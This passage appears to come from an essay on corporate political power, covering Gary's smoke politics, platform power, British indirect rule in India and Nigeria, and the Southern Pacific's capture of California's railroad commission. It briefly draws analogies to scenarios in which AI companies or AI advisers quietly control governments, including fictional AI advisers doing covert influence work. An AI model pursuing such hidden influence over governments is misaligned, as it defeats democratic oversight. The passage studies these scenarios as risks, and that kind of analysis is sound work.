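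This answers Polsby fairly well. Crenson had grounds for picking smoke from the infinite list of things Gary might have acted on, because the city next door had legislated on it and some Gary residents were trying to get their city to do the same.

The comparison is weaker evidence of what caused the delay, because Gary and East Chicago differed in two ways. Gary had both a single dominant company and a strong party organization. Data from the 51 cities help to separate the two effects. In general, a strong party made it harder for the pollution issue to grow. But where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances. Crenson attributed this to the party's wish to gain influence with industry. If that holds for Gary, its party should have sped up the law, which makes U.S. Steel the likelier cause of the delay. However, reputation is hard to measure through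 interviews, because leaders in a city that had ignored its smoke might have concluded from the inaction that industry was powerful.

Differences between governments could also matter. Szymanski (2025), in *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio*, compares two heavily industrialized states that both worried about staying competitive. New Jersey still built a much stronger system of air pollution control after the war, and Szymanski looks for the explanation in the institutions each state had inherited. Crenson's two cities were in the same state but had different city governments.

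The comparison also doesn't rule out consent. Lukes admits that people's preference for clean air is beyond dispute only if they can have it without losing their jobs. Gary's residents had more to lose if U.S. Steel left than East Chicago's residents had if one of their several steel companies left. Some people in Gary may have thought it over and preferred the smoke to the risk of losing their jobs. Crenson makes a good case that dependence on one company kept air pollution off the agenda, which is the second face of power. His evidence doesn't show how many people were afraid, resigned or content.

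### Companies that customers defend

U.S. Steel's silence was good strategy if the activist was right that a fight would have helped his side. Pepper Culpepper's 2011 work on "quiet politics" suggests that companies often gain from avoiding public attention. Business does best when the public isn't watching, because it then benefits most from knowing more than the other participants. Companies therefore usually prefer a meeting with regulators to a parliamentary hearing. Regulators value expertise and careful argument, while legislators may respond to whatever has made voters angry.

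Culpepper and Thelen argue that technology firms such as Amazon, Google and Uber have "platform power", which comes from the loyalty of the people who use them every day. Politicians leave these firms alone because they don't want to be blamed for taking away something that voters rely on. A large platform can have customers who both depend on it and love it, whereas U.S. Steel's customers depended on it without loving it, and Lego's love it but could live without it. An AI company with enough daily users might have both advantages too.

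This kind of protection lets a company welcome a public fight. When American cities proposed rules that Uber disliked, it often added a button to its app that let riders complain to the city government. Surveys suggest why such campaigns can work. In early 2018, after a long scandal over false stories in the 2016 election, 56 percent of Americans thought technology companies should restrict false information online, even if that somewhat limited freedom of information, but only 39 percent wanted the government to do so.

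Platform power fits awkwardly into the three faces. It keeps proposals off the agenda, as the second face does, but users may have no grievance to suppress, because they really do get cheap rides and good search results. Culpepper and Thelen accept that Google and Facebook may also shape what people want, which would be the third face, but they don't think this sets platforms apart, since other companies influence opinion too.

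The protection can also disappear quickly. Culpepper and Thelen argue that it weakens when people think of themselves as citizens rather than consumers. In Denmark, taxi companies and unions turned the argument about Uber into one about tax evasion and the welfare state. The largest union paid for comic videos about a driver named Poul Uberman, which got 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people, and Uber lost. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting data through the big platforms. Public anger helped make the privacy law that the European Parliament was then working on considerably stricter.

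Loyal customers also have to be people the government answers to. Airbnb has had more trouble with city governments than Uber, partly because its customers are mostly visitors, who can't vote in the cities they visit. Airbnb responded by taking its case to the European Commission, where it could claim to speak for travelers from the whole continent.

Culpepper and Thelen doubt that angry consumers can restrain platforms for long, because consumers soon forget what angered them. They expect more from courts and competition authorities, which don't have to please a platform's users. India's telecommunications regulator showed this kind of independence in 2016. Facebook wanted to offer Indians a free but limited set of internet services, so it spent $45 million on a publicity campaign and urged its users to write to the regulator. The regulator complained that Facebook was turning a consultation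 into an opinion poll, and ruled against the company.

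## British indirect rule in India and Nigeria

Unlike U.S. Steel in Gary, the British in India signed agreements with local rulers and sent officials to deal with them. By the middle of the nineteenth century the British controlled the whole subcontinent, but much of it still had Indian kings with their own courts, laws and tax collectors. Historians call this indirect rule, which means governing a population through its existing rulers, who keep their titles but obey on important matters. In 1910 the British recognized about 680 of these kingdoms, known as princely states. Iyer (2010), in *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*, puts their share at about 45 percent of India's area and 23 percent of its people.

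Until 1858 the outside power in India was itself a company. In 1765 the East India Company gained the formal right to collect the revenue of Bengal and Bihar. The Nawab of Bengal kept his title, but the Company's governor, Robert Clive, now had the money and the troops. As Clive prepared to leave for England, he urged his colleagues to keep this arrangement. In a letter to his successor dated 16 January 1767, held by the British Library as *Copy of a letter to Harry Verelst*, he wrote that the Nawab had only the "name" and "shadow" of authority left, but that they had to go on treating that shadow with respect.

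Clive could grant favors through the Nawab's government and also use it as an excuse to refuse them. When the Nawab's officers stopped some Dutch boats, the head of the Dutch settlement at Chinsura asked Clive to get them released. Clive spoke to the Nawab's minister, who was to free every boat with proper papers. But Clive told the Dutch chief that it would be highly improper for him to interfere if any boats carried undeclared goods. The arrangement can't have fooled the Dutch chief, since he had known to ask Clive.

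By the mid-nineteenth century, even supervising the Nawab had become a job for people the government had no use for. *Indirect Rule in the British Empire* (Fisher 1984) mentions Henry Torrens, an official who loved poetry and whose colleagues found him odd. Torrens took his posting to the Nawab's court at Murshidabad as a clear sign that the government meant to "shelve" him.

### How to control a prince

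Control usually began with a treaty. The British at first wanted little more than to preserve the status quo among the Indian powers (Wilkinson 2023, *A Time of Trouble*), but Richard Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798, was more ambitious. Wilkinson's *Weak Ties in a Tangled Web?* (2019) dates the main alliances to 1798 for Hyderabad, 1802 for Poona, 1817 for the Maratha ruler Sindhia and 1818 for Nagpur. By then the British had defeated their strongest rivals in central India, and the princely states accepted them as the "paramount power."

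Some treaty terms were narrow, such as the requirement that the ruler of Panna abolish the burning of widows. Other terms were so vague that the British could decide for themselves whether a prince had complied. The ruler of Awadh (Oudh in British spelling) had to adopt policies "conducive to the prosperity of his subjects."

Under a typical alliance, the prince also paid for a subsidiary force, a body of Company troops stationed in his territory. The force protected him from his neighbors and from rebels, but Company officers commanded it, and the Company could also use it against him. Many treaties also limited the size of his own army. A state that bought all its AI defenses from one company, as in Cotra's scenario, would be in a similar position.

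The British also took over the princes' foreign relations. A prince needed their permission to declare war, deal with other states or employ Europeans. The restriction on employing Europeans took away the most obvious way to build an army that could match the Company's, and the restriction on dealing with other states kept the princes from allying with each other or finding another protector.

The resident, a British official who lived at the prince's court, made sure the prince behaved. He controlled the state through "advice," a word that both Fisher and the legal historian Saksena put in quotation marks. The resident had no formal right to govern, and in principle the prince could ignore him, but the subsidiary force gave the prince a good reason not to.

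How much a resident controlled varied widely. At Delhi, which the Company occupied in 1803, the resident effectively ruled in place of the Mughal emperor. The residents attached to Sindhia and the Raja of Berar were closer to ambassadors. Even in Lucknow, the capital of Awadh, a prince could ignore advice. The Asian Review of Books' review of *Empire of Influence*, Wilkinson's 2023 book on the residents, retells an episode from 1816 in which the Nawab asked the governor-general for the property of a dead relative. The governor-general refused, but the Nawab celebrated in public as though he had agreed, and the baffled resident reported the festivities to his superiors.

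Like the superiors in Aghion and Tirole's model, residents depended on better-informed subordinates. Their Indian secretaries, called munshis, understood court customs far better than they did, so a resident had to leave a good deal to his munshi while appearing to be in charge. The Company worried about how munshis used this influence. Fisher's *Indirect rule in India* (1991) therefore studies the Indian staff of the residencies alongside the residents and the rulers. An outsider who governs through local institutions has to rely on people with local knowledge, who have their own interests.

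Debt made a prince more dependent. Besides the cost of the troops, many princes owed the British an annual tribute. In Iyer's data, tribute ranged from nothing to 28 percent of a state's revenue. A prince who fell behind could lose territory, and with it some of the revenue he needed to pay. Of the 269 modern Indian districts that came under direct British rule, 61 did so because a ruler ceded or granted them, usually after failing to pay debts or tribute.

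The British also influenced who would rule next. A new ruler needed their recognition, and rivals within the royal family knew it. *The Residents of the British East India Company at Indian royal courts*, Wilkinson's doctoral thesis, describes how residents were drawn into family feuds. In 1808 the Nizam, the ruler of Hyderabad, refused to attend a party the resident was giving in his honor, although he had seemed to look forward to it. He had heard a rumor that the Company would depose him and put his brother on the throne. The resident didn't dare deny it outright, because that might have made the Nizam more suspicious. This was anticipated reaction, as in Gary.

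These arrangements gave the British effective control over war and diplomacy, the decisions they cared about most. A prince could not have decided these matters differently. But princes ran their own schools, courts and tax systems with considerable freedom, and the British usually waited for them to adopt British laws and currency voluntarily.

### Annexation and the revolt of 1857

Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856, thought that Britain should annex princely states when it had the chance, instead of ruling through their princes. Under his Doctrine of Lapse, a state passed to the Company if its ruler died without a natural heir, even if he had adopted one. Earlier governors had often recognized adopted heirs. Dalhousie took Satara, Sambalpur, Jhansi and Nagpur in this way. He also took Berar from the Nizam over unpaid debts and, in 1856, annexed Awadh on the grounds that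 its ruler had governed badly.

Openly replacing Indian rulers must have looked easy. Iyer counts 34 modern districts that the British annexed in these years, compared with 21 in the twelve years before. The British took only two of the 34 by conquest, while they took 16 through lapse and 12 by accusing the rulers of misrule.

In 1857, a year after the annexation of Awadh, Indian soldiers in the Company's army mutinied, and the British took until the end of 1858 to suppress the revolt. The Crown took over India's administration from the Company. Queen Victoria's proclamation of 1858 announced, "We desire no extension of our present territorial possessions," and her government assured the princes that it would recognize adopted heirs. The remaining princely states survived until the British left in 1947.

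The evidence that annexation caused the revolt is mixed. Awadh was home to many of the mutinous soldiers, and the dispossessed Rani of Jhansi became one of the best-known leaders of the rebellion. But Punjab, which the British had annexed only in 1849, provided many of the troops who helped them put down the revolt. Historians also disagree about what the revolt was. Some see a planned war of independence, others an uncoordinated rising by soldiers who felt that the British threatened their religion, and others a mutiny over pay and careers.

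The princes' conduct during the revolt is better evidence for the value of indirect rule. Many of those who still had thrones sent soldiers and equipment to the British or protected Europeans in their territory. They had something to lose if the British fell, or at least if they backed the losing side. Iyer treats the British promise to stop annexing states as partly a recognition of this help. After the revolt, the British believed that keeping the princes made them safer.

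The British kept the right to step in when a princely state's misgovernment threatened to cause disorder, and they used it often. Between 1858 and 1947 they deposed a ruler in 21 of the 71 states in Iyer's main sample, usually replacing him with a brother, son or cousin. Lord Curzon, viceroy from 1899 to 1905, forced fifteen rulers to abdicate or temporarily give up their powers. Replacing a ruler evidently caused less trouble than abolishing his throne.

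### Did people fare better under the princes?

Dalhousie's policy also gave economists an unusual way to compare direct and indirect rule. A simple comparison of districts after independence shows crop yields about 24 percent higher in those the British had ruled directly, even allowing for differences in geography. But the higher yields might come from better land rather than from British rule, because the British had preferred good farmland. The districts they annexed get about 1,500 millimeters of rain a year, while those of the princely states get about 1,080.

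Iyer avoids this problem by looking at states that the British had not annexed before 1848. In some of them, the ruler died without a natural heir while Dalhousie was in office. Such a death made annexation much more likely but presumably had little to do with the quality of the soil, so it works somewhat like a lottery (economists call it an instrumental variable).

In districts where the ruler died without an heir during those years, the share of villages with a good road in the 1981 and 1991 censuses was 13.4 percentage points lower than elsewhere, after controlling for geography. But such a death raised the chance of direct British rule by only about 67 percentage points, because the British didn't annex all of these states and annexed a few others for different reasons. The estimated effect of direct British rule is therefore a reduction of 13.4 divided by 0.67, or about 20 percentage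 points, which is large given that 43 percent of villages had such a road on average.

Using the same method, Iyer found that direct British rule left 37 percent fewer villages with middle schools and 70 percent fewer with small local health centers. In the early 1990s, poverty was almost 40 percent higher in the formerly British districts and infant mortality was a third higher. The British advantage in farming disappeared. As a check, Iyer looked at rulers who died without heirs between 1858 and 1884, when Britain no longer annexed states when this happened, and found that these deaths had no significant effect on public services overall.

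The main weakness of Iyer's evidence is the small number of cases. Only eight states in the data lost a ruler without an heir during Dalhousie's term, and only four of them stayed annexed. When Iyer used a statistical test suited to small samples, the overall difference in public services was barely significant. The difference was also smaller when she matched districts with similar ones.

The difference did not last either. Iyer and Weir (2024), in *The Colonial Legacy in India*, repeated the analysis with newer censuses. In 2001 the estimated gap in middle schools was still 8 percentage points, close to the 1991 figure, but the estimate was now too uncertain to distinguish from zero. By 2011 the estimated gap was less than one point. Iyer and Weir credit government programs that aimed to give every village the same basic services.

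Research on other outcomes is mixed. *The Geography of Corporate Investment* (Kundu and Vats, 2025) compared neighboring districts on either side of the old borders and found 8 to 10 percent less investment where the British had ruled directly. But Iyer and Weir list studies that associate direct rule with more private investment, greater empowerment of women and less inequality in landholding.

The princes collected more tax per person, but Iyer found that this didn't explain why they provided more schools and roads. Her more promising explanation is that a prince could lose his throne for misrule. Where the British had deposed a ruler, the district later did no better than those under direct British rule. The threat of removal may have kept the other princes careful. Princes also stayed in office much longer than British officials, who moved so often that in 1936 two-thirds of district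 officers had held their posts for less than a year.

This research all compares two forms of British control, so it doesn't show how India would have done without either. It does suggest that people can live fairly well under a government that has lost its independence. If so, bad schools and roads would be a poor sign of such a government.

### Emirs and warrant chiefs

British officials later copied the Indian system elsewhere. Fisher describes the princely states as a conscious model for those who wanted to extend the empire into Malaya and Africa without the expense and political difficulties of annexation. The best-known of these officials was Frederick Lugard, who conquered northern Nigeria at the start of the twentieth century. The Muslim emirs there already had courts, officials and taxes. Lugard kept the emirates, replaced emirs who resisted him, and placed British residents alongside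 the ruling emirs.

Southeastern Nigeria had no emirs. Most Igbo communities made decisions through councils, elders and associations rather than a single ruler, so the British had nobody obvious to rule through. They appointed chiefs instead and gave them warrants as proof of their authority. According to the African Economic History Network's *Continuity or Change?*, these warrant chiefs got their power mainly from the colonial decree that appointed them.

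In late 1929, women across the southeast rose against the system in the Women's War. A rumor that the government was about to tax women set off the protests, and crowds attacked the native courts where warrant chiefs judged cases. Colonial forces shot and killed dozens of women. Afterwards the British abandoned the warrant chiefs and looked for local institutions that people might recognize as their own.

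Fear of a new tax might have caused unrest under any ruler, so the Women's War is not a clean test of whether legitimacy matters. But the northern emirs had taxed their subjects before the British arrived, which made a tax demand from them at least familiar. Warrant chiefs had no claim to obedience that predated the British. When they imposed an unpopular policy, people could see that it came from the British, and the chiefs gave the British little of the protection that Clive had expected from the Nawab's name.

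Müller-Crepon (2020), in *Continuity or Change?*, found the same pattern more widely. Local records from eight British colonies in Africa show that British officials put in less administrative effort and left more power to local authorities where centralized institutions had existed before colonization. The French, who had more administrators and a more uniform plan of government, didn't adapt in this way. Under them, seven out of ten precolonial states lost their line of rulers, twice the rate under the British. The choice of indirect rule therefore depended both on the institutions the outsiders found and on how much of the governing they were willing to do themselves.

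It may also depend on how long they have been there. *On the Origins of Direct Rule* studies armed groups in eastern Congo that at first collect taxes through village chiefs. A group relies more on the chief where he has more power over the villagers than it does. Over time the group learns to collect taxes itself and takes over administering justice, until it no longer needs him. India under Dalhousie also seemed to be moving toward direct rule until the revolt. The Congolese evidence makes it less likely that Kastner's executive would keep a powerless president forever, especially if AI systems could quickly learn everything the president's officials knew.

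Keeping a local ruler can also change how he rules. The political scientist Mahmood Mamdani argued in *Citizen and Subject* (1996) that indirect rule made African chiefs into despots. A chief backed by the colonial government needed his subjects' consent much less than before, and he often judged, taxed and policed them. *State Building Lessons from the British Empire* (2021) accepts that the British cultivated despotic local authority and that it did lasting harm, but denies that the despotism followed from the principles of colonial state-building. On that view, the British could have ruled through local leaders who still answered to their communities.

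Mamdani's criticism is hard to reconcile with India's schools and roads, unless the British supervised India's princes differently from Nigeria's rulers. The depositions Iyer describes suggest that the threat of removal from above can partly replace accountability to the public. But the British mainly objected to misrule that led to disorder, so a prince who kept his subjects quiet by force was in less danger of being deposed than one whose subjects rebelled.

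### The army behind the advice

Princes listened to British residents because Britain had an army, and no AI company has one. According to Common Dreams, William Dalrymple, a historian of the East India Company, thinks today's technology companies lack this power but are becoming more closely tied to the American military. In June 2025 the US Army made senior executives of Palantir, Meta and OpenAI lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit. Dalrymple argues that direct access to federal power gives technology companies one advantage over their eighteenth-century counterparts. Unlike the East India Company's officers, however, reserve officers take their orders from the army, not from a company.

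The end of British rule showed how much had depended on force. In June 1947, with the British about to leave, the Nizam of Hyderabad announced that he would "resume the status of an independent sovereign." *From Raj to Republic* finds that his claim fitted a long tradition of imperial law, under which Hyderabad had been sovereign yet subordinate. After almost 150 years of alliance with the British, his title still meant enough for him to try to use it. Indian troops entered Hyderabad in September 1948 and ended its independence.

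The British were also open about much of what they did. They signed treaties, stationed troops in plain view and fired gun salutes, with more guns for higher-ranking princes. India is good evidence that a surviving government can be useful to those who control it, but because much of this control was open and the princes didn't have to win elections, it is weaker evidence that anyone could control a modern democracy in secret.

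The political scientist Allison Stanger nevertheless used British India as a model for technology companies in a 2025 essay. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where she is a faculty associate, she compares the East India Company's gradual colonization of India with the rapid spread through American public life of DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team in the second Trump administration. She expects the change to proceed through algorithms that capture information systems, critical infrastructure used as a weapon, and cryptocurrency that escapes public accountability. She warns that without immediate intervention, democracies risk "permanent subordination to unelected digital sovereigns."

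Stanger's analogy is more about colonization in general than about the princely states, but her point about infrastructure also roughly fits the subsidiary force. Unlike the princes, who had signed away the right to seek another protector, American agencies can still change suppliers, at least where another company sells an equally good product.

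## The Southern Pacific Railroad and California, 1870s to 1911

California's politicians, unlike India's princes, had to win elections, and the state held them on schedule throughout the decades when the Southern Pacific Railroad dominated its politics. The company had no army and no treaty that gave it a say in government. Yet in 1890 even its new president, Collis Huntington, complained about how far its influence reached. He told a reporter that a man who wanted to be a constable thought he first had to get permission at Fourth and Townsend streets, the company's San Francisco headquarters.

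Huntington and three other Sacramento merchants, Leland Stanford, Charles Crocker and Mark Hopkins, had built the Central Pacific, the western part of the first transcontinental railroad, in the 1860s. They later built the Southern Pacific, and Californians came to treat the two companies as one. At first the railroad depended on the government. Issel and Cherny calculate in *Politics of Business* that the companies received more than 10 million acres of public land, as well as federal bonds that netted nearly $21 million. California also took over the interest on $1.5 million of railroad bonds for twenty years.

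### One way to market

Before the railroad, farmers and merchants in the interior relied on river steamers, and competition could greatly lower what they paid. Daggett (1922), in *Chapters on the History of the Southern Pacific*, reports that the dominant steamer company charged $6 or $8 a ton between San Francisco and the inland ports. When a rival boat arrived from Oregon, the rate to Stockton fell to $3. In 1869 the steamer company sold its boats to the Central Pacific, which then owned the main alternative to shipping by rail.

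Customers were already angry in 1868. The districts that used the line sent the legislature many petitions for lower rates, and a newspaper correspondent in Sacramento heard that traders who complained about their rates got worse treatment. A railroad that could set a different rate for each town and shipper could reward its friends and punish its critics without breaking any law then in force. In Frank Norris's novel *The Octopus* (1901), a railroad agent decides how much more the farmers can stand. In *Richard White on Frank Norris, The Octopus, and the Southern Pacific Railroad*, the historian calls Norris's account of how railroads set rates quite accurate.

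Towns without a railroad also depended on the company, because they wanted one. Daggett thinks legislators from these districts were especially receptive to the suggestion that unfavorable laws would delay construction. U.S. Steel had the same kind of power over Gary, though the railroad was more willing to state the threat openly.

### Passes, retainers and friendly editors

Free tickets were the cheapest favor the company could offer. California's 1879 constitution forbade railroads to give passes to public officials, but they kept doing it. Fremont Older's *My Own Story* (1919), the memoir of a San Francisco newspaper editor, describes lobbyists handing out blue tickets to legislators and reporters when the legislature adjourned for the weekend. State supreme court judges openly traveled on annual passes. Older once rode a transcontinental train on which only three or four people had paid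 for their tickets.

Lawyers and lobbyists cost more. Between 1875 and 1885 the Central Pacific's general and legal expenses averaged over $500,000 a year, and nobody properly explained where the money went. Huntington gave his chief assistant in Washington $5,000 or $10,000 at a time without asking what he did with it. The railroad also employed members of Congress while legislation was pending, which Huntington considered legitimate.

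The Southern Pacific could buy newspapers' support for less. It paid Older's paper, the *Bulletin*, $125 a month for "friendliness." The payment covered only about 4 percent of the roughly $3,000 a month the paper was losing when he became managing editor in 1895, but he felt the paper couldn't afford to give it up. Many country editors settled for an annual rail pass for themselves and their wives.

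The company could also help people who already agreed with it get into office. Older's friend James Waymire once asked Stanford, by then a US senator, to support him for a federal judgeship. Stanford replied that he liked and trusted both Waymire and the other candidate, Joseph McKenna, but that Waymire leaned toward "the protesting people," while McKenna honestly believed in protecting corporations. McKenna got the job and later reached the US Supreme Court. Waymire was a disappointed candidate and Older repeats his story secondhand, so Stanford may have been less candid than the story suggests. Still, the company would not need to bribe a judge chosen this way, and the judge would not even need to know why he had been preferred.

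### How the railroad captured its regulator

California set up a board to supervise railroads in 1876, but the companies refused to give it the reports the law required, and the legislature abolished it two years later. Then drought and unemployment brought a workers' movement into politics, and a convention wrote a new state constitution. The constitution created a commission of three elected members who could set rates, inspect the railroads' books and impose heavy penalties. One delegate compared the commissioners to the triumvirs of ancient Rome. Supporters answered that somebody had to control rates and that the legislature was slow, lacked expertise and was open to corruption. The constitution also barred a railroad that cut its rates to beat a competitor from raising them again without official consent.

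The first commissioners, J. S. Cone, C. J. Beerstecher and George Stoneman, took office in 1880. Cone was a rich rancher and a friend of Stanford's. Beerstecher was a San Francisco lawyer from the workers' movement who earned perhaps $50 a month. Stoneman, a Democratic politician, expected Beerstecher to vote with him, which would have given the public's side a majority, but Beerstecher usually voted with Cone.

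The commission approved most of the rates and all of the accounting methods the railroads already used. Stoneman once looked through their books, couldn't understand them, and had no power to bring in an expert who could. The commission therefore relied on what the company said about itself as much as the council does in the Apex scenario.

In February 1881 the commissioners agreed to lower passenger fares and adopted freight rates that mainly helped farmers in the north of the state, where Cone had his ranch. Cone then took the figures to the railroad's offices for comment. The company objected that the reductions would damage its credit while it was selling bonds to pay for construction. Cone and the company agreed that it would accept the freight rates and he would not press for the lower fares until at least October. Daggett found no evidence that the other commissioners had authorized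 Cone to negotiate.

The commission did nothing more about fares for a year and a half. In September 1882 Cone and Stoneman voted for a maximum of four cents a mile, but the next month the commission suspended the new limit to give the railroads a hearing. Stoneman, who was about to become governor, then resigned. Beerstecher moved to postpone the matter and attended no more meetings. In two years and seven months, the only reductions the commission had secured were the freight cuts the company had accepted.

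Beerstecher left office at least $12,000 richer, equal to his entire salary for three years. Cone had bought some 34,000 acres of railroad land for about $29,200, or 86 cents an acre. A settler with a good claim to part of the tract had tried to buy that part first, but the railroad's land agent turned him down, saying that commissioners had more power than the czar of Russia and that he could not risk a quarrel with one. Cone also bought a ranch in April 1881 and sold it that September to the Southern Pacific's treasurer for a $100,000 profit.

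A legislative committee concluded that only bribery could explain Beerstecher's conduct, and that Cone had sacrificed the state's interests out of friendship for Stanford. Daggett agreed but noted that the evidence was circumstantial. Even if no bribes were paid, the bargain over fares is a clear case of capture, because the commission had the legal right to decide and had voted unanimously, yet one commissioner let the company choose which half of the decision would take effect. Bachrach and Baratz would have counted this as a demand defeated after it had been approved.

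### The Colton letters

Californians could soon read in Huntington's own letters how he worked. He had written regularly to David Colton, a junior partner in San Francisco, and had expected his partners to throw away each letter after reading it. Colton died in 1878. His widow later sued the surviving partners, and the letters became public at the trial in 1883. The New York *Sun* printed them that December, according to the library record for *How congressmen are bribed*, a pamphlet of extracts. Another hostile pamphlet, *How Members of Congress Are Bribed*, reported that about 200 of nearly 600 letters were in evidence.

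The letters discuss politics much as they discuss loans and construction. In one, Huntington tells Colton that "the boys are very hungry" in Washington and that it will cost a good deal to be saved. In another, he guesses that $5,000 would be enough to have Arizona's legislature called together by "the people" to grant the railroad a favorable charter. He also proposes getting rid of a hostile congressman from San Francisco by running a second Democrat to split the vote and elect a Republican.

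Huntington also sent a man named Gwynn to the South, hoping he would argue there against government subsidies, which a rival railroad was seeking. Gwynn was to write to a third person in NewJersey, never to Huntington, because public knowledge of whom he was working for would hurt the company. Kastner's fictional AI advisers do a similar job on a larger scale.

Huntington denied ever telling anyone to buy votes. Daggett didn't believe him, but also thought the public overestimated how much the company spent on bribes. Bribery is clumsy and hard to hide on a large scale, and a railroad had patronage, passes and special rates to offer instead.

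The same letters show that Huntington often lost. For years he fought a bill that would make the railroads start paying what they owed the federal government, but Congress passed it in 1878 as the Thurman Act. He wrote that no worse group of men than that Congress had come together "since man was created." He complained of exhaustion, begged Colton to find someone to buy him out, and worried about finding the money for both Washington and the January interest payments.

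The exposure did the company surprisingly little harm in California. In 1885 the state's legislature sent Stanford to the US Senate. Huntington had wanted the seat for a friend, and his quarrel with Stanford became public when he replaced Stanford as the railroad's president in 1890. Huntington promised then that the company would stay out of politics.

### Herrin's bureau and the Santa Cruz convention

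The company stayed in politics, and from the 1890s its chief lawyer, William F. Herrin, ran what people called its Political Bureau. Older recalls that anyone who wanted a political favor went to the Republican boss, the Democratic boss or the railroad's lobbyists in Sacramento, all of whom answered to Herrin. When the governor was a Republican, people who needed something from him went to Herrin's office instead. Older had reasons to stress his old enemy's power, but he is more believable because he also admits things that embarrass his own newspaper.

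If Herrin could control the nominations, he did not have to control the voters. Parties chose their candidates at conventions, and party leaders could appoint some of the delegates. A 1908 report in the newspaper archive YoreAnaheim describes one district where the Republican machine appointed 24 delegates, who joined its 21 elected ones and outvoted everyone else. When elected delegates challenged the appointments, the convention refused to admit them.

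The best-known example is the 1906 Republican convention at Santa Cruz, which dropped the sitting governor, George Pardee, in favor of James Gillett. *'Shame of California' was set in Santa Cruz* (Swift, 1999) credits railroad lobbyists with helping to arrange the nomination. The San Francisco delegation followed Abraham Ruef, a lawyer who controlled the city's mayor. According to a reader's note on *Herriman Saturday* (2007), a series about old newspaper cartoons, Ruef backed Gillett in return for control of jobs on the San Francisco waterfront. The note is thin evidence for the exact terms, though some bargain would fit what both men were doing.

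Gillett still had to win the election, and he did, with 40 percent of the vote. The Democrat got 38 percent, and William Langdon, San Francisco's district attorney, got 14 percent as a third-party candidate. Most voters chose someone other than Gillett, but they split their votes.

### How the company lost control

Ruef's success did not last long. The case against him, according to the Bancroft Library's *Finding Aid to the Collection of San Francisco Graft Prosecution Records, 1906-1911*, was that he had arranged, with the help of Mayor Eugene Schmitz, for public utility companies to bribe the city's supervisors. W. W. Norton's *The Progressive Movement and Its Impact on California Politics* adds that President Theodore Roosevelt supplied federal agents under William J. Burns to investigate. Schmitz lost his office and Ruef went to prison. The railroad was not the main target, but the trials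 ruined one of the men who had just helped choose the governor, and newspaper readers learned from them how such deals worked. Older, who had helped start the prosecution, later regretted some of its methods and admitted that the reformers had once or twice sunk to Ruef's level to convict him.

In 1907 two newspapermen, Chester Rowell of Fresno and Edward Dickson of Los Angeles, founded the Lincoln-Roosevelt League to take the Republican Party away from the railroad. It never had more than about a hundred members. In a 1908 statement, preserved by YoreAnaheim, the league called the party organization a "creature" of the Southern Pacific's bureau. It particularly objected to an "endless chain," the Santa Cruz convention's attempt to let its executive committee make appointments.

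The league's first results were mixed. In the primaries of May 1908, according to a partisan report in YoreAnaheim, reformers won 80 percent of San Francisco's delegates and 40 of the 100 from Los Angeles, where the local boss had previously controlled every delegate. But Herrin's side won the legislative primaries that August. The Anaheim Gazette's *What's Doing in Politics* (1908) called it a Pyrrhic victory because the machine had needed every one of its supporters to win.

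Reformers now had enough seats to pass some of what they wanted. Franklin Hichborn's *Story of the Session of the California Legislature of 1909* recounts how opponents defeated a stronger railroad law and an amendment to let citizens propose laws, and weakened a bill for a direct primary, in which a party's voters choose its candidates. The weakened law still took the choice of a candidate for governor away from the convention.

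The league's candidate in 1910 was Hiram Johnson, who had helped prosecute Ruef. He toured the state by car and promised to kick the Southern Pacific out of politics. In August he beat three conservatives in the Republican primary, and in November he won the governorship with 46 percent of the vote. The Democrat, Theodore Bell, also opposed the railroad, so the company had in effect lost the election once Johnson won the primary.

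The new legislature drafted constitutional amendments, which voters approved in October 1911. The amendments created the initiative, which lets citizens propose laws; the referendum, which lets them reject laws the legislature has passed; and the recall, which lets them remove officials before their terms end. They also strengthened the Railroad Commission. That December, the California Legislature's *Public Utilities Act* (1911) extended the commission's authority to utilities in general.

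### Fat men in an octopus suit

Reformers had good reason to exaggerate the power of the railroad they had defeated. The historian William Deverell argued in his 1994 book *Railroad Crossing* that the company had much less influence over politics and the press than its enemies claimed. As Kornweibel's 1995 review of the book summarizes his case, newspapers criticized the railroad almost from the beginning, and its opponents, who ranged from strikers to conservative businessmen, agreed on little else. White, who has read Huntington's correspondence, found that the executives were quarrelsome and often inept. He likens the railroad's agents to "a group of fat men in an Octopus suit" who did bargain with judges and fix elections, but did it badly.

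Richard Orsi goes further in *Sunset Limited*, his history of the company, which Publishers Weekly describes as a defense of the railroad. According to the University of California Press summary, Orsi stresses that the company tied its own interests to the region's growth. A railroad earns money by carrying crops and people, so it had good reason to want California to prosper. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, α was well above zero, though it might still have been low on who should get the profit from a ton of wheat.

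Several of the company's defeats support these revisionists. It wanted a federally funded deep-water harbor at Santa Monica, but the federal government funded one at San Pedro instead. Even J. M. Bassett, a former secretary to Stanford who attacked Huntington in weekly open letters, conceded in 1895 that voters had recently ended the company's control of the governor's office, the Railroad Commission and the government of San Francisco. In his letters, he mostly asked rhetorical questions about how long the company had run everything "before" the last election.

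Other defeats hurt the company less than they seemed to. In 1896 Older's *Bulletin* helped James Phelan, a rich reformer, defeat the machine and become mayor of San Francisco. Older had counted on Herrin not caring much about a purely local contest, and he was right. The railroad kept paying the *Bulletin* its $125 a month. The constitution of 1879 looked like a catastrophe for the company, whose lawyer said it was conceived in "communistic malice," but the commission determined in its first three years what the new rules meant in practice.

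Counting wins and losses, as Dahl did in New Haven, would make the Southern Pacific look weaker than it was, because many of its defeats were in public contests, while some of its most valuable victories came later and attracted less attention. The revisionists are right that it never ruled California in the sense of getting its way on everything that mattered to it, but it did capture a regulator, and for long periods it had a large say in who could run for office.

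Historians still dispute how much of this depended on corruption. According to White's notes on a Stanford University site, R. Hal Williams, a historian of California's Democrats, saw no role for corruption in one political fight of the period, while Ward McAfee made a very strong case that it mattered.

### Which ingredient was decisive?

California had real elections all along, but they were not enough to end the railroad's political control. Voters could defeat the company's allies, as they did in 1894, but the machine still chose the next candidates. An independent press wasn't enough either. Newspapers had attacked the railroad since the 1860s, and the publication of the Colton letters changed little. The press was more effective when editors such as Rowell and Dickson also organized voters, and when the publishers of papers like the *Bulletin* found that fighting the machine increased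 circulation.

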